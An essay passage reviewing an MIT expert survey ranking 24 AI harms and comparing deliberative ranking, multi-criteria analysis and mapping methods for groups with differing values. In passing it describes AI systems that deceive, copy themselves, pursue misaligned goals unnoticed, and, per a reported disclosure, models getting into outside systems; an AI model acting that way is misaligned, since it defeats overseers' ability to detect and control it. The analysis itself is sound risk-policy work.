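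The experts gave their first ratings in September. In October and November, they could change their ratings after seeing the anonymous comments, a language model's summary of those comments, and charts of the panel's answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The 24 harms were the subdomains of MIT's risk repository. Experts rated only the harms they said they knew about, roughly eight each. For each harm, they divided 100 points among five severity levels according to how likely each level was by 2030. Dividing points is better than choosing one cell of a matrix because an expert can put 60 points on "substantial" and still leave 10 on "catastrophic". They rated each harm twice, once for "business as usual", in which organisations and governments add no new safeguards against AI risks, and once for "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective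 efforts to reduce those risks.

The severity scale had ten columns, one for each kind of harm. Four of them, slightly shortened, look like this:

| Level | Deaths and injuries | Financial loss | Unequal treatment | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **5, catastrophic** | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Global collapse, or authoritarian lock-in |
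| **4, severe** | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, up to apartheid-like conditions | Authoritarian takeover |
| **3, substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Systematic voter suppression |
| **2, minor** | Injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear or systemic discrimination | Election interference |
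| **1, negligible** | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most noticeable bias | At most minor violations |

The other six cover infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, civil rights and privacy. If a harm could fit several columns, experts had to use the highest level, according to the online dashboard of MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the study.

### What counted as a catastrophe

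Under that instruction, a harm is catastrophic once it passes the easiest threshold in the top row, which is probably the financial one. Treating a $100 billion loss as equal to a million deaths means valuing each death at $100,000, about a hundredth of the figure US regulators have used. At the regulators' rate, a $100 billion loss is as bad as 10,000 deaths, which falls under "severe" in the column for deaths.

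Some participants noticed that the financial threshold was low. One took it to be $20 billion a year, presumably $100 billion spread over five years, and wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed it. Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 a year each lost a year's work, the loss would count as catastrophic even in a future that was going well for society. An expert who counts such losses could put the chance of catastrophe at 90%, while one who pictures a million deaths could put it at 1%, even if both expect the same events.

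It was also unclear what to compare the harm with. One participant gave the example of a formula for estimating kidney function that works less well for some groups of patients, so some of them die waiting for a transplant. The harm could include all those deaths, or only the ones that a realistic alternative would have prevented. When Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, presented the results online, a reader named Vasco Grilo similarly asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk instead of just AI. If they hardly changed, AI might simply have become associated with dangers that existed anyway.

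Saeri and colleagues have doubts about the anchors too. They suspect that the harm from authoritarian lock-in might be closer to that of 100 million deaths than one million, in which case the scale understates it. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot with six experts because some of the risks already did more damage than that each year. This left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level, and one participant asked where to put them. The team decided against a sixth level because it would make the survey more tiring, but extending "severe" up to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

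The scale had no column for harm to animals or to AI systems themselves, even though "AI welfare and rights" was one of the 24 entries. The team told experts to adapt the civil rights column for this entry, but they found that difficult. One thought it more than 99.999% likely that there was nothing to worry about, but added that if there was, people might cause far more suffering than all factory farming has. Others worried that people would make bad decisions because they wrongly believed AI systems can suffer. Saeri and colleagues left this entry out of their main charts and warn against reading its low ratings as a judgement that it is unimportant.

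### The ranking

Under business as usual, the experts' average probability of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 harms. These five had the highest average severity:

| Harm | Average severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Catastrophe, pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dangerous capabilities** | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| **Competitive dynamics** | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
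| **Weapons and cyberattacks** | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| **Power centralisation** | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| **False information** | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception, hacking and self-copying that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own goals. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

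With pragmatic mitigations, five harms stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%). All 24 stayed at 5% or more. The team deliberately kept its description of the mitigations short, so the experts did not all imagine the same measures. The fall from 16.6% to 7% for competitive dynamics may reflect optimism about a treaty, company rules or something else. One participant objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody economises on safety in a nuclear plant.

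The list's order means little, though it might seem to please both A and B by putting concentrated power and unemployment next to weapons and dangerous AI. The top five harms differ by 0.05 on a five-point scale, and their intervals overlap. The average also treats the steps between levels as equal, although "substantial" stops at 99 casualties and "catastrophic" begins above a million deaths. A harm that is certain to be substantial therefore averages 3, the same as a harm with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic.

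B's main concern, loss of control to AI systems that pursue their own goals, isn't in the top five by average severity. Yet the experts gave it about a 17% chance of catastrophe under business as usual, more than they gave false information, which is in the top five. Whether loss of control ranks above misinformation therefore depends on whether a reader ranks the same answers by average severity or by chance of catastrophe.

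MIT FutureTech's *Severity & Concern*, on the team's website, also describes a chart similar to a risk matrix, which places each harm by its expected severity and by the likelihood of significant harm. Unlike in an ordinary matrix, both positions come from the same 100 points, so an expert who moves points from "negligible" to "severe" raises the harm on both axes. The chart therefore separates rare disasters from frequent nuisances less clearly than its layout suggests.

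Combining the probabilities into one figure would be a worse mistake. The researchers warn against it in MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), because the categories overlap. For example, an AI system that helps to design a bioweapon belongs under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. If 18 harms each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, treating them as independent would put the chance of at least one at 85% (1 − 0.9¹⁸), which ignores this overlap.

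Several of the 24 harms cause others. Slattery calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks" (Burnham, *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*). One participant gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe because it leads to racing and unsafe systems, but another gave lack of transparency a low chance because its effects belonged under the harms that follow from it. These two participants might well agree about how AI causes damage and differ only about which harm to count it under.

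### How far apart the experts were

The intervals in the table show how much the average might shift with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of the experts' opinions. A large panel can have a precise average even when its members disagree strongly.

The interval for dangerous capabilities lets us roughly estimate how much the experts disagreed. About 120 experts rated this harm, and an interval of 9.5 percentage points with a panel of that size implies a standard deviation of around 25 points, which is larger than the average of 21.5%. If three quarters of the panel had said 7% and the rest 65%, the average and standard deviation would match the study's, although nobody would have given an answer near the average. The real answers were surely less neatly divided, but a spread that wide around so low an average means that many experts were well below it and some were far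 above.

Saeri and colleagues write that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes are, especially for harms without a track record, such as misalignment and power centralisation. They had a rule for when experts agreed, but didn't apply it to severity because it works on single ratings, and for severity each expert spread 100 points over five levels. That is a fair reason not to use this rule, but they could have used another, such as the share of experts within ten points of the median. Without one, the severity ranking is an average that can't be treated as a consensus.

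The experts also disagreed about which harms worried them most. Each could choose three of the 24, whatever their field. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice, picked by 26.8% of the panel, followed by power centralisation (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), loss of consensus reality (21.6%) and dangerous capabilities (21.6%). Nearly three quarters of the panel left out even the most common choice, which was picked only about twice as often as the 12.5% expected if everyone had chosen at random.

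### Where the consensus rule applied

Besides severity, the experts rated how vulnerable seven kinds of actor and 14 sectors of the economy were to each harm, and how responsible each actor was for dealing with it. These ratings used ordinary five-point scales. For consensus, at least 90% of the answers had to be within one point of the median, and a majority had to be exactly on it. (The main text sets that majority at more than 60%, the supplement at more than 50%.)

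By this rule, the experts agreed on many points. They mostly rated users and the wider public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data as minimally vulnerable. For most harms, they assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated information, finance and national security as the most exposed sectors.

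Agreement was strongest at the extremes. Where the median for an actor was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met the rule, compared with 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of this difference is arithmetic. A median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, so the majority requirement is met almost automatically, while a median of 3 can easily come from answers scattered over the whole scale. The other requirement is harder to meet at a median of 5, because only two levels are within one point of 5 and three are within one point of 3. The experts probably did agree more about the clear cases, but by less than the gap between 81% and 14% suggests.

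For A and B, agreement about who should act may be more useful than a shared ranking, because both could press the same companies and regulators while disagreeing about which harm comes first. But the experts' comments show some limits to this kind of agreement. The survey defined responsibility as a mixture of obligation, ability and causal influence, and participants separated these in different ways. One rated governments and regulators as minimally responsible for fraud, reasoning that judges aren't responsible for crimes. Others rated them as highly responsible because only they can make binding rules. These experts could still hold the same view of what regulators ought to do. Another participant thought users should answer for discrimination more than the makers of general-purpose AI, just as people who misuse knives should answer for the harm more than knife makers.

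The survey also did not ask which measures would work or which ones governments should adopt. MIT FutureTech's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* attributes calls for stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination to the experts, but the researchers inferred these from the ratings. Many panel members did sign the paper, which has 188 co-authors and proposes regulation, liability and mandatory insurance as possible tools. The signatories include a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose president is a prominent advocate of B's concerns, as well as people from banks, standards groups and universities. This suggests that a mixed group can endorse a fairly general call for action, but panel members who disliked the text were free not to sign.

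### A different panel for every harm

Experts rated severity only in their own fields, so each row of the ranking comes from a different group, though the groups may overlap. They ranged from 34 experts for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Under pragmatic mitigations, the 12% for environmental harm therefore comes from at most 34 people, and the 12% for weapons and cyberattacks from at most 84.

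Specialists rated the severity of each harm because they know more about it than outsiders do, and because this kept a long survey bearable. But people often enter a field because they already worry about it, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that this may have raised the ratings. The ranking would not change if all the ratings rose equally, but nobody knows whether they did. There is some reason to doubt it, since overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the whole panel's concerns but 20th in the severity ratings given by specialists in each harm. That difference may also arise because the severity scale leaves out things that people care about.

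The arrangement has a more basic fault as a test of agreement between groups. In the first example, A scored discrimination at 20 and B scored catastrophe at 15. If each group had rated only its own main concern, the joint table would contain only those two scores. The dispute wouldn't appear, because the groups disagree about how to rate each other's main concerns.

In the real study, 100 experts claimed knowledge of discrimination and 125 of AI systems that pursue their own goals. The experts averaged eight fields each, so many of them probably rated both harms. Separate results for those who rated both and those who rated only one would show how much the specialists' own concern matters. With a shorter list of ten or so harms, A and B could avoid the problem by having everybody rate all of them.

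### Whether anyone changed their mind

Holding several rounds lets participants revise their ratings, but neither the paper nor its supplement reports how many did, or in which direction. They also don't compare ratings by region, employer or profession, and the background data don't include whether a participant puts present harms or catastrophes first.

The published comments show that some participants changed their ratings. After reading the others' reasons, one changed the rating for schools and universities from minimally to highly vulnerable to harms from several AI systems interacting. Another changed a rating for racing between developers after concluding that it could lead to quite severe harm. Others wrote that they kept their ratings even though the majority disagreed. The team selected these comments for clarity and range, so the comments can't show whether changing or keeping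 a rating was more common.

Later rounds also came with each expert's earlier answers already filled in. This saved time but made leaving a rating unchanged the easiest option, so stable ratings might reflect either firm conviction or too little time to reconsider. The 58 people who did not finish may also have affected the results, because a panel can appear to converge when its dissenters drop out. The team has put its data online. A useful first check would be to compare the top-three choices of the discrimination specialists with those of the people who work on misaligned AI, since everyone chose from the same list.

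### Who was on the panel

Men made up 68% of the panel. Among those with a recorded region, 79% came from North America or Europe, while three people came from Latin America and the Caribbean and two from Africa. Nearly half of those with a recorded employer worked at universities, and nine people worked at leading AI companies. Panelists had to study or manage AI harms, so people who had only experienced them, for example by losing welfare benefits to a faulty system, could not take part. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the analysis.

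The researchers chose specialists over forecasters with a proven record because few forecasters know 24 technical fields. They accept that this may have made the ratings less accurate, since specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Those estimates are not directly comparable with this trial's, because the tournaments defined a catastrophe as about 800 million deaths, while this trial required only $100 billion in damage. The final ratings date from November 2025, before Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into outside systems, and some experts might answer differently now.

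Saeri and colleagues sort the remaining disagreements by type. They consider those over vulnerability largely factual, so better evidence could in principle settle them. They see those over responsibility as largely a matter of values, such as how much blame a distant supplier deserves. They attribute much of the disagreement over severity to the lack of past cases. This is close to the account A and B need of where they differ, but the researchers supplied it and the experts never had to agree to it. It also leaves out the misunderstandings over the $100 billion threshold and the word "responsible", which clearer questions could remove.

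The team thinks the Delphi method reveals disagreements of this kind but doesn't resolve them. After reading one another's reasons, some experts still held that AI has no goals of its own. Others expected that by 2030 AI systems would be able to do a week or two of an engineer's work unaided, with a real chance that nobody would notice their misaligned aims. The team suggests trying adversarial collaboration next in such cases, although the 2023 trial of that method did little to narrow the gap between its two groups.

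## Methods built for groups with different values

The Delphi trial averaged its experts' severity ratings, although some of their disagreement was about values. Other methods are designed for people who weigh harms differently. Government bodies and researchers have used them on air pollution, nuclear waste and genetically modified crops, and the results give some idea of what A and B could expect.

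### Deliberative risk ranking

In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001) at Carnegie Mellon University describe a procedure they developed for small groups to rank risks. They wanted to correct two faults in earlier rankings: organisers had described risks inconsistently, and nobody had checked whether another group would produce the same order.

Analysts begin by writing a summary sheet for each risk, always in the same format. It gives the expected deaths and illnesses per year, the most deaths in a single event, the uncertainty in the estimates, and how far people can control their own exposure. Groups of about ten then meet for most of a day:

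1. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
2. Each participant ranks the attributes, such as deaths or uncertainty, by importance. The organisers calculate the order of risks that these answers imply.
3. Participants compare the calculated order with their own and think about why the two differ.
4. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each participant ranks the risks alone again and is free to depart from the group.

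The calculated order can reveal a conflict in someone's own views. For example, a member of group A might call deaths the most important attribute but still rank discrimination above bioweapons. That person could change the ranking or explain what the attributes leave out, such as the humiliation of being treated as a suspect.

Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the procedure on 218 risk managers, who ranked the dangers facing pupils at an invented school. Willis, DeKay and colleagues (2004), in *Ecological Risk Ranking*, added environmental damage and asked 23 laypeople to rank ten hazards in an invented county. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* (2010) describes a trial in China with five groups of eight or nine people. The researchers measured agreement by averaging the correlations between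 every pair of participants' rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Participants | Agreement at the start | Agreement at the end |
|---|---|---|
| **218 risk managers** | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| **23 laypeople** | 0.39 | 0.87 |
| **Five groups in China** | 0.29 | 0.70 |

The risk managers ranked the risks similarly even though they didn't always agree on which attributes mattered most, which is the result most relevant to A and B. This can happen when one risk is worse than another in most respects, because almost any set of priorities then gives the same order. Agreement was lower for a set of risks that Morgan and her co-authors called "high-variance", so the method works better on some lists than on others.

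Willis, DeKay and their co-authors suggest that agreement rose because people corrected their misconceptions and clarified their values. Group pressure is another possible reason. In a statistical comparison, the laypeople's final rankings followed the group's ranking (a coefficient of 0.84) far more closely than their own first ranking (0.17). This could be because they learned from the group or because they found it awkward to disagree after a day together.

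### A national ranking in the United Arab Emirates

The Environment Agency–Abu Dhabi used the method to prepare a national plan for environmental health. *Prioritizing Environmental Health Risks in the UAE* (Willis, MacDonald Gibson and colleagues, 2010) describes how 73 stakeholders in five groups ranked 14 risks. The analysts had good data for the summary sheets, including complete death records and medical insurance records for 2008. *Environmental Risks to Public Health in the United Arab Emirates* (MacDonald Gibson and Farah, 2012) gives updated estimates of about 650 deaths a year from outdoor air pollution and 290 from indoor air pollution.

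All five groups ranked outdoor air pollution first. In the final individual rankings, its average position was 1.3 out of 14, ahead of indoor air pollution at 3.3 and industrial workplaces at 3.6. Average agreement within the groups ranged from 0.17 to 0.52 at the start and from 0.45 to 0.93 at the end, and the rise was statistically significant in four of the five. Group pressure can't explain why separate groups chose the same top risk, but the sheets they had all read might.

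Most participants also approved of giving their group's ranking to the agency for use in decisions. Their average approval was 4.36 on a scale from 0 to 6, and 70% answered 4 or more. But only 56 of the 73 participants stayed long enough to submit a final ranking, and people who disliked the process may have been more likely to leave.

Participants still disagreed about drinking water. Five ranked it as the second most important risk and four ranked it last. Those who ranked it low pointed out that desalination plants remove the contaminants and that many residents drink bottled water. Those who ranked it high replied that many homes store water in rooftop tanks, where it can become contaminated again. Testing the tanks would have taken longer than the one-day workshop allowed.

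The agency sometimes kept a risk in the plan because groups disagreed about it. Coastal water pollution ranked 12th on average, but it stayed in because one group had placed it in the top seven. A and B could use the same rule to keep a risk that a minority feels strongly about, even if its average rank is low. This would make the list longer. The agency's plan covered eight areas and proposed 216 measures, and with only one year for the whole project, the agency had no time to compare their cost-effectiveness in detail.

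### Scores and weights for radioactive waste

Multi-criteria decision analysis is a more formal way to compare options. A group lists the options and criteria, scores every option on every criterion, and gives each criterion a weight. An option's total is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its criterion's weight.

The British government had tried for three decades to find a long-term home for its more dangerous radioactive waste, but local protests or planning inquiries had defeated one proposal after another. In 2003 it appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) to start again. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) describes how the committee compared 14 options. The main choice was between long-term storage, which needs people to guard and rebuild the stores, and geological disposal, which seals the waste deep underground. Under a variant called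 phased disposal, the repository would stay open for up to several hundred years before being sealed.

Specialists supplied the scores at workshops in December 2005, using 27 detailed criteria under 11 headings. Nearly 200 experts advised CoRWM, according to Nuclear Engineering International. They came from many disciplines and included people from the nuclear industry, regulators and environmental groups. Fewer environmentalists took part than CoRWM had hoped, particularly in the safety workshop, and it acknowledged that this may have made the scores look more agreed than they were. It invited comments on the scores and later used those comments to test the result.

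The committee's members set the weights themselves, in public. They drew on the views of four citizens' panels, stakeholder meetings, pupils at 15 schools and several thousand people who had worked through a discussion guide. For each criterion they asked how large the difference was between the top and bottom of the scoring scale, and how much that difference mattered. This method, called swing weighting, keeps an important criterion from counting heavily when the options hardly differ on it. If no AI policy on a list changed the chance of extinction, even B should give extinction no weight in choosing between them.

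The table shows the committee's weights for high-level waste, next to a set that it used to test the views of environmental groups.

| Criterion | Committee's weight | Weight in the environmental groups' test |
|---|---|---|
| **Public safety, first 300 years** | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| **Security** | 23.3% | 15.6% |
| **Burden on future generations** | 16.0% | 10.7% |
| **Flexibility** | 16.0% | 15.6% |
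| **Worker safety** | 7.7% | 5.2% |
| **Environment** | 7.1% | 15.6% |
| **Ease of implementation** | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| **Amenity (noise, traffic, views)** | 1.7% | 10.7% |
| **Jobs and local economy** | 0.9% | 0.6% |

### How far the result survived

With the committee's weights, every form of geological disposal scored higher than every form of storage. Members then ran a sensitivity analysis, changing the weights and scores to see whether the ranking held. Halving the weight on future burdens left disposal ahead of storage. Storage would have come out ahead only if flexibility had carried about 35% of the total weight, more than twice its actual share. The committee tested cost separately, and storage still did worse when members combined the lowest estimates for storage with the highest for disposal.

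The environmental groups' test was the most severe, because it changed scores as well as weights. Disposal lost its advantage on future burdens, since a leaking repository could leave people with an expensive clean-up. Phased disposal lost its extra credit for flexibility, on the view that politics might prevent anyone from retrieving the waste. Ordinary geological disposal still came first, but only just ahead of underground stores near the existing sites, and phased disposal fell below some of the storage options.

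So the preference for disposal was robust, at least for high-level waste. For uranium, which is less hazardous and might be useful as fuel, small changes in the weights for burden and flexibility put storage first.

All these calculations left out the central question of whether buried waste would stay contained for many thousands of years, so no change in the weights could have settled a disagreement about it. They covered only 300 years, because regulators were unlikely to accept that anybody could look after the stores for longer, and disposal and storage could not be compared fairly beyond that. The committee discussed long-term containment separately, and most members were confident that the waste would stay contained. When the committee endorsed its draft recommendations in April 2006, however, one member recorded a "fundamental concern" that nobody had sufficiently demonstrated long-term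 safety.

Committee members also compared the options as a whole, without dividing them into criteria, and checked the result against the weighted totals. The two mostly agreed. This check was sensible because combining one group's scores with another group's weights can produce a ranking that nobody holds, as averaging can.

Members finally reached consensus on a package of recommendations. They took consensus to mean a willingness to support the package, not complete agreement with it. The package called for geological disposal, secure storage in the meantime in case disposal was delayed or failed, research into alternatives, and a right for host communities to withdraw up to a set point. Members could not agree on how soon to close the repository. Most of the citizens and stakeholders consulted afterwards supported the package. Environmental groups liked many parts of it, but most still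 opposed geological disposal as the end point.

### What the critics said

In December 2004, the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee objected that the government had made CoRWM start from a "blank sheet of paper", and it doubted CoRWM's technical expertise (Nuclear Engineering International). Two former CoRWM members, Keith Baverstock and David Ball, went further and alleged "a trade-off of sound science for public relations" (Times Higher Education, *Science lost in PR, nuclear duo warn*). The government had dismissed Baverstock in April 2005 after rejecting his allegation that CoRWM was incompetent, and Ball resigned because he thought Baverstock was being victimised.

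The Lords wrote a year before the specialists scored the options, so their complaint can't be about the scores. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, did examine the scores and was milder. In *waste management options*, it found them reasonable in general, with a few exceptions, but had misgivings about how the committee summarised them. It also pointed out that many options were compatible and urged the committee to combine them, as the final package did. Dietz and Morton (2011) argue in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks* that the committee would have handled uncertainty better with explicit probabilities. That criticism would apply more strongly to AI, where much of the dispute is about how likely a catastrophe is.

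In *Nuclear risk management on stage*, some of the analysts who worked on the weighting call the recommendations "remarkably well-received". These analysts are hardly neutral, but the committee's independent evaluator also judged the analysis valid and useful, despite its limitations.

### Three AI harms and two criteria

A and B could run a small sensitivity analysis. Suppose they score three harms from 0 to 100 on two criteria, current damage and risk of catastrophe within ten years. The scores are invented, though the Delphi panel also considered catastrophe more likely from weapons and cyberattacks than from loss of control.

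| Harm | Present damage | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| **AI-assisted cyberattacks** | 80 | 60 |
| **Discrimination by automated decisions** | 70 | 10 |
| **Loss of control** | 10 | 50 |

If present damage has a weight of w, the risk of catastrophe has the remaining weight, 1 − w, and the total for each harm is

- w × present damage + (1 − w) × risk of catastrophe.

| Weight on present damage | Cyberattacks | Discrimination | Loss of control |
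|---|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| **20% (Group B)** | 64 | 22 | 42 |
| **40%** | 68 | 34 | 34 |
| **80% (Group A)** | 76 | 58 | 18 |
| **100%** | 80 | 70 | 10 |

Cyberattacks come first at every weight because they score highest on both criteria. The groups can agree on that without settling their difference over values. Discrimination moves ahead of loss of control into second place when the weight rises above 40%. A's and B's weights are on opposite sides of 40%, so more precise weights wouldn't help them agree on the order of those two harms. If both weights were between 50% and 90%, the ranking would be the same whatever their exact values, and the groups could stop arguing about weights.

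However, the agreement on cyberattacks depends on the scores. If B raises the catastrophe score for loss of control from 50 to 90, the total for loss of control at B's weight becomes 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 90, or 74, which is higher than the 64 for cyberattacks. A result that holds at every possible weight can still change when somebody disputes one score. A and B should therefore vary the scores as well as the weights, as the waste committee did in its hardest test.

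### Multi-criteria mapping

Multi-criteria mapping gives each participant a separate analysis and never merges the analyses, whereas the waste committee used one set of criteria and one main set of weights for everybody. Stirling and Mayer (2001), in *A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk*, tried the method during the British controversy over genetically modified food. Andy Stirling studied technology policy at the University of Sussex, and Sue Mayer worked for GeneWatch UK, which monitors genetic technologies. They thought official assessments of genetically modified crops ignored many possible effects.

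In multicriteria mapping, a researcher interviews each participant individually. Stirling and Coburn (2014) later wrote the *Multicriteria Mapping Manual* for this procedure. Every participant starts with the same set of options, may add others, and chooses the criteria for judging them. The participant then scores each option twice on every criterion, once under optimistic assumptions and once under pessimistic ones, explains the difference, and finally weights the criteria. Each option gets a range instead of a single total, and the researchers can compare the ranges across participants.

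The aim is to limit the influence of researchers and their sponsors over how the question is framed. The University of Sussex's *Multi Criteria Mapping* says "the participant should be in the driving seat". This would partly answer critics who distrust a risk table because someone else chose its rows and scales.

Stirling and Mayer recruited participants from different sides of the British debate over genetic modification and asked them to compare ways of producing oilseed rape with and without it. They concluded that the method was feasible and promising, but claimed only "modest insights" for policy. Their study was a pilot meant to show the participants' views, so it offers no figure for convergence to compare with those from the Emirates.

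Researchers have since used mapping on a larger scale. Between 2003 and 2006, a team of 27 in nine countries interviewed more than 180 people about 12 strategies against obesity, from food labels to taxes, according to the University of Sussex's *Multicriteria Mapping*. In a related method, deliberative mapping, a group of citizens and a group of specialists assess the options in parallel, then meet to discuss them. STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* mentions its use on radioactive waste and the shortage of donor kidneys.

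A simplified map of the three AI harms shows what A and B would get. In this example, they keep their weights and all the scores above except the one for catastrophe through loss of control. A gives that risk a range of 5 to 50, and B gives it 50 to 90.

| Harm | A's total | A's rank | B's total | B's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | 76 | 1 | 64 | 1 or 2 |
| **Discrimination** | 58 | 2 | 22 | 3 |
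| **Loss of control** | 9 to 18 | 3 | 42 to 74 | 1 or 2 |

Both groups always place cyberattacks in their top two. Loss of control is last for A even on A's most pessimistic assumptions, so A's ranking stays the same across that range. B's ranking can change, because loss of control needs a catastrophe score of at least 77.5 to total 64 or more, and evidence for a lower score would move cyberattacks to the top for B as well. Averaging the two groups' totals would hide this.

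Mapping produces several lists, which is a drawback for a government that needs one. An official could also choose the map that suits a decision already made. But anyone can see which views the official left out, which is harder when a method averages the views.

### What carries over to AI

The participants in the Emirates had a large advantage over A and B, because analysts could estimate most of the risks from health records and decades of research on pollution. A summary sheet on AI-assisted fraud or biased hiring could contain similar evidence. A sheet on loss of control could describe the incidents of 2026, but A and B disagree about how likely loss of control is, and a single estimate would favor one group. The sheet should therefore print both groups' estimates with the reasons for each.

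Discussion would probably also change fewer minds about AI than it did in the Emirates, where people's rankings moved closer together within a day. In the 2023 study of AI forecasts, the sceptics and worried researchers hardly moved in eight weeks, though that study measured probabilities rather than rankings. Still, people learn more from a fact sheet when the facts are new to them, and the AI forecasters already knew most of the arguments.

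Radioactive waste was also an easier subject than AI because the waste already existed, so even firm opponents of nuclear power had to accept that somebody would do something with it. The committee took no position on new nuclear power stations, which probably made it easier for opponents to take part. With AI, people disagree about whether to build more powerful systems. A and B could copy the committee by limiting the exercise to systems already in use and stating that the result doesn't endorse building others. This would leave out the future systems that B worries about most, so B would need a separate assessment of those.

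The 300-year limit is a warning for the same reason. If A and B shorten the period or drop a criterion to make their options comparable, they should say which dispute that change removes.

Parts of these methods have already been applied to AI. In 2025, the design teams that Jung and colleagues studied followed steps much like those of a deliberative ranking, and Vei and colleagues ran a sensitivity analysis on their ranking of AI harms. Neither study recruited people with opposed views about AI. A trial with A and B could do so at modest cost. Several mixed groups would work separately, using sheets that both A and B had checked, and participants would privately rank ten harms before and after discussion. If the mixed groups converged on the same harms, group pressure would be an unlikely explanation. If they didn't, the participants' separate weights and scores would show whether to look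 for more evidence or to accept a difference in values.

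## Moving from ratings to joint action

A and B may rate every harm, compare their reasons and still disagree about which harm comes first. They have to settle this disagreement only if the harms compete for the same money, attention or legislative time. Suppose they propose five measures that cost $20 million each. If the government has $100 million, it can pay for all five, so the order doesn't matter. If it has $80 million, the groups have to agree on which measure is least important but can leave the other four unranked. They have to agree on which comes first only if the government has just $20 million.

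More money doesn't help when a measure reduces one harm and increases another. If a company publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), outside researchers can study it more closely and a few large firms have less control over the technology, but criminals can also remove the safeguards. A and B would have to weigh those benefits against that risk. Audits of hiring software and tests for dangerous abilities don't conflict in this way, so they compete only if money or attention is scarce.

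### Whether the two concerns compete

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction from AI increases hype and investment, which then draw attention away from present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks this argument into steps and questions each one. For example, ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the talk of extinction, and a boom in investment need not make anyone care less about bias.

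Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, directly tested part of the argument in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

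The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one. Their effect on ratings of present harms was inconsistent:

| Change in rating of present harms (scale of 1 to 10) | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| **Impact** | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| **Likelihood** | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The distraction argument predicts a drop like this one of 0.42, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The drop did not recur in the larger third experiment. People there thought present harms were more likely than catastrophes, regardless of which headlines they had read.

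*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the website LessWrong, concludes that the distraction claim is untrue. The experiments don't support so strong a conclusion. Participants rated each kind of harm on its own scale, so they could give both a 10, whereas a legislator with time for one bill has to choose. Five headlines are also little exposure compared with years of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more carefully that the result counts against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, regulators' attention and institutions' agendas.

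There is less evidence on institutions. In August 2023, three months after the extinction statement, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $1.33 million over three years, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. The foundation also gave $1.1 million over two years to the research institute that Timnit Gebru founded, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. President Biden's executive order on AI in October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. However, at Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international and national processes were better suited to bias and misinformation.

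These cases make it unlikely that funding for work on present harms collapsed in 2023. They can't show whether it would have grown faster if nobody had talked about extinction, because interest in every aspect of AI rose after the release of ChatGPT. Better evidence would come from decisions that divide a fixed amount of money or time, such as how a foundation splits its annual AI budget or which bills a committee hears.

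A and B can therefore ask, for each decision, whether it draws on a fixed total, since they have no good reason to assume that one group's gain is always or never the other's loss. Sætra and Danaher suggest that, while politicians are interested, the groups might even join forces to push for regulation that covers both sets of risks.

### Backing one measure for different reasons

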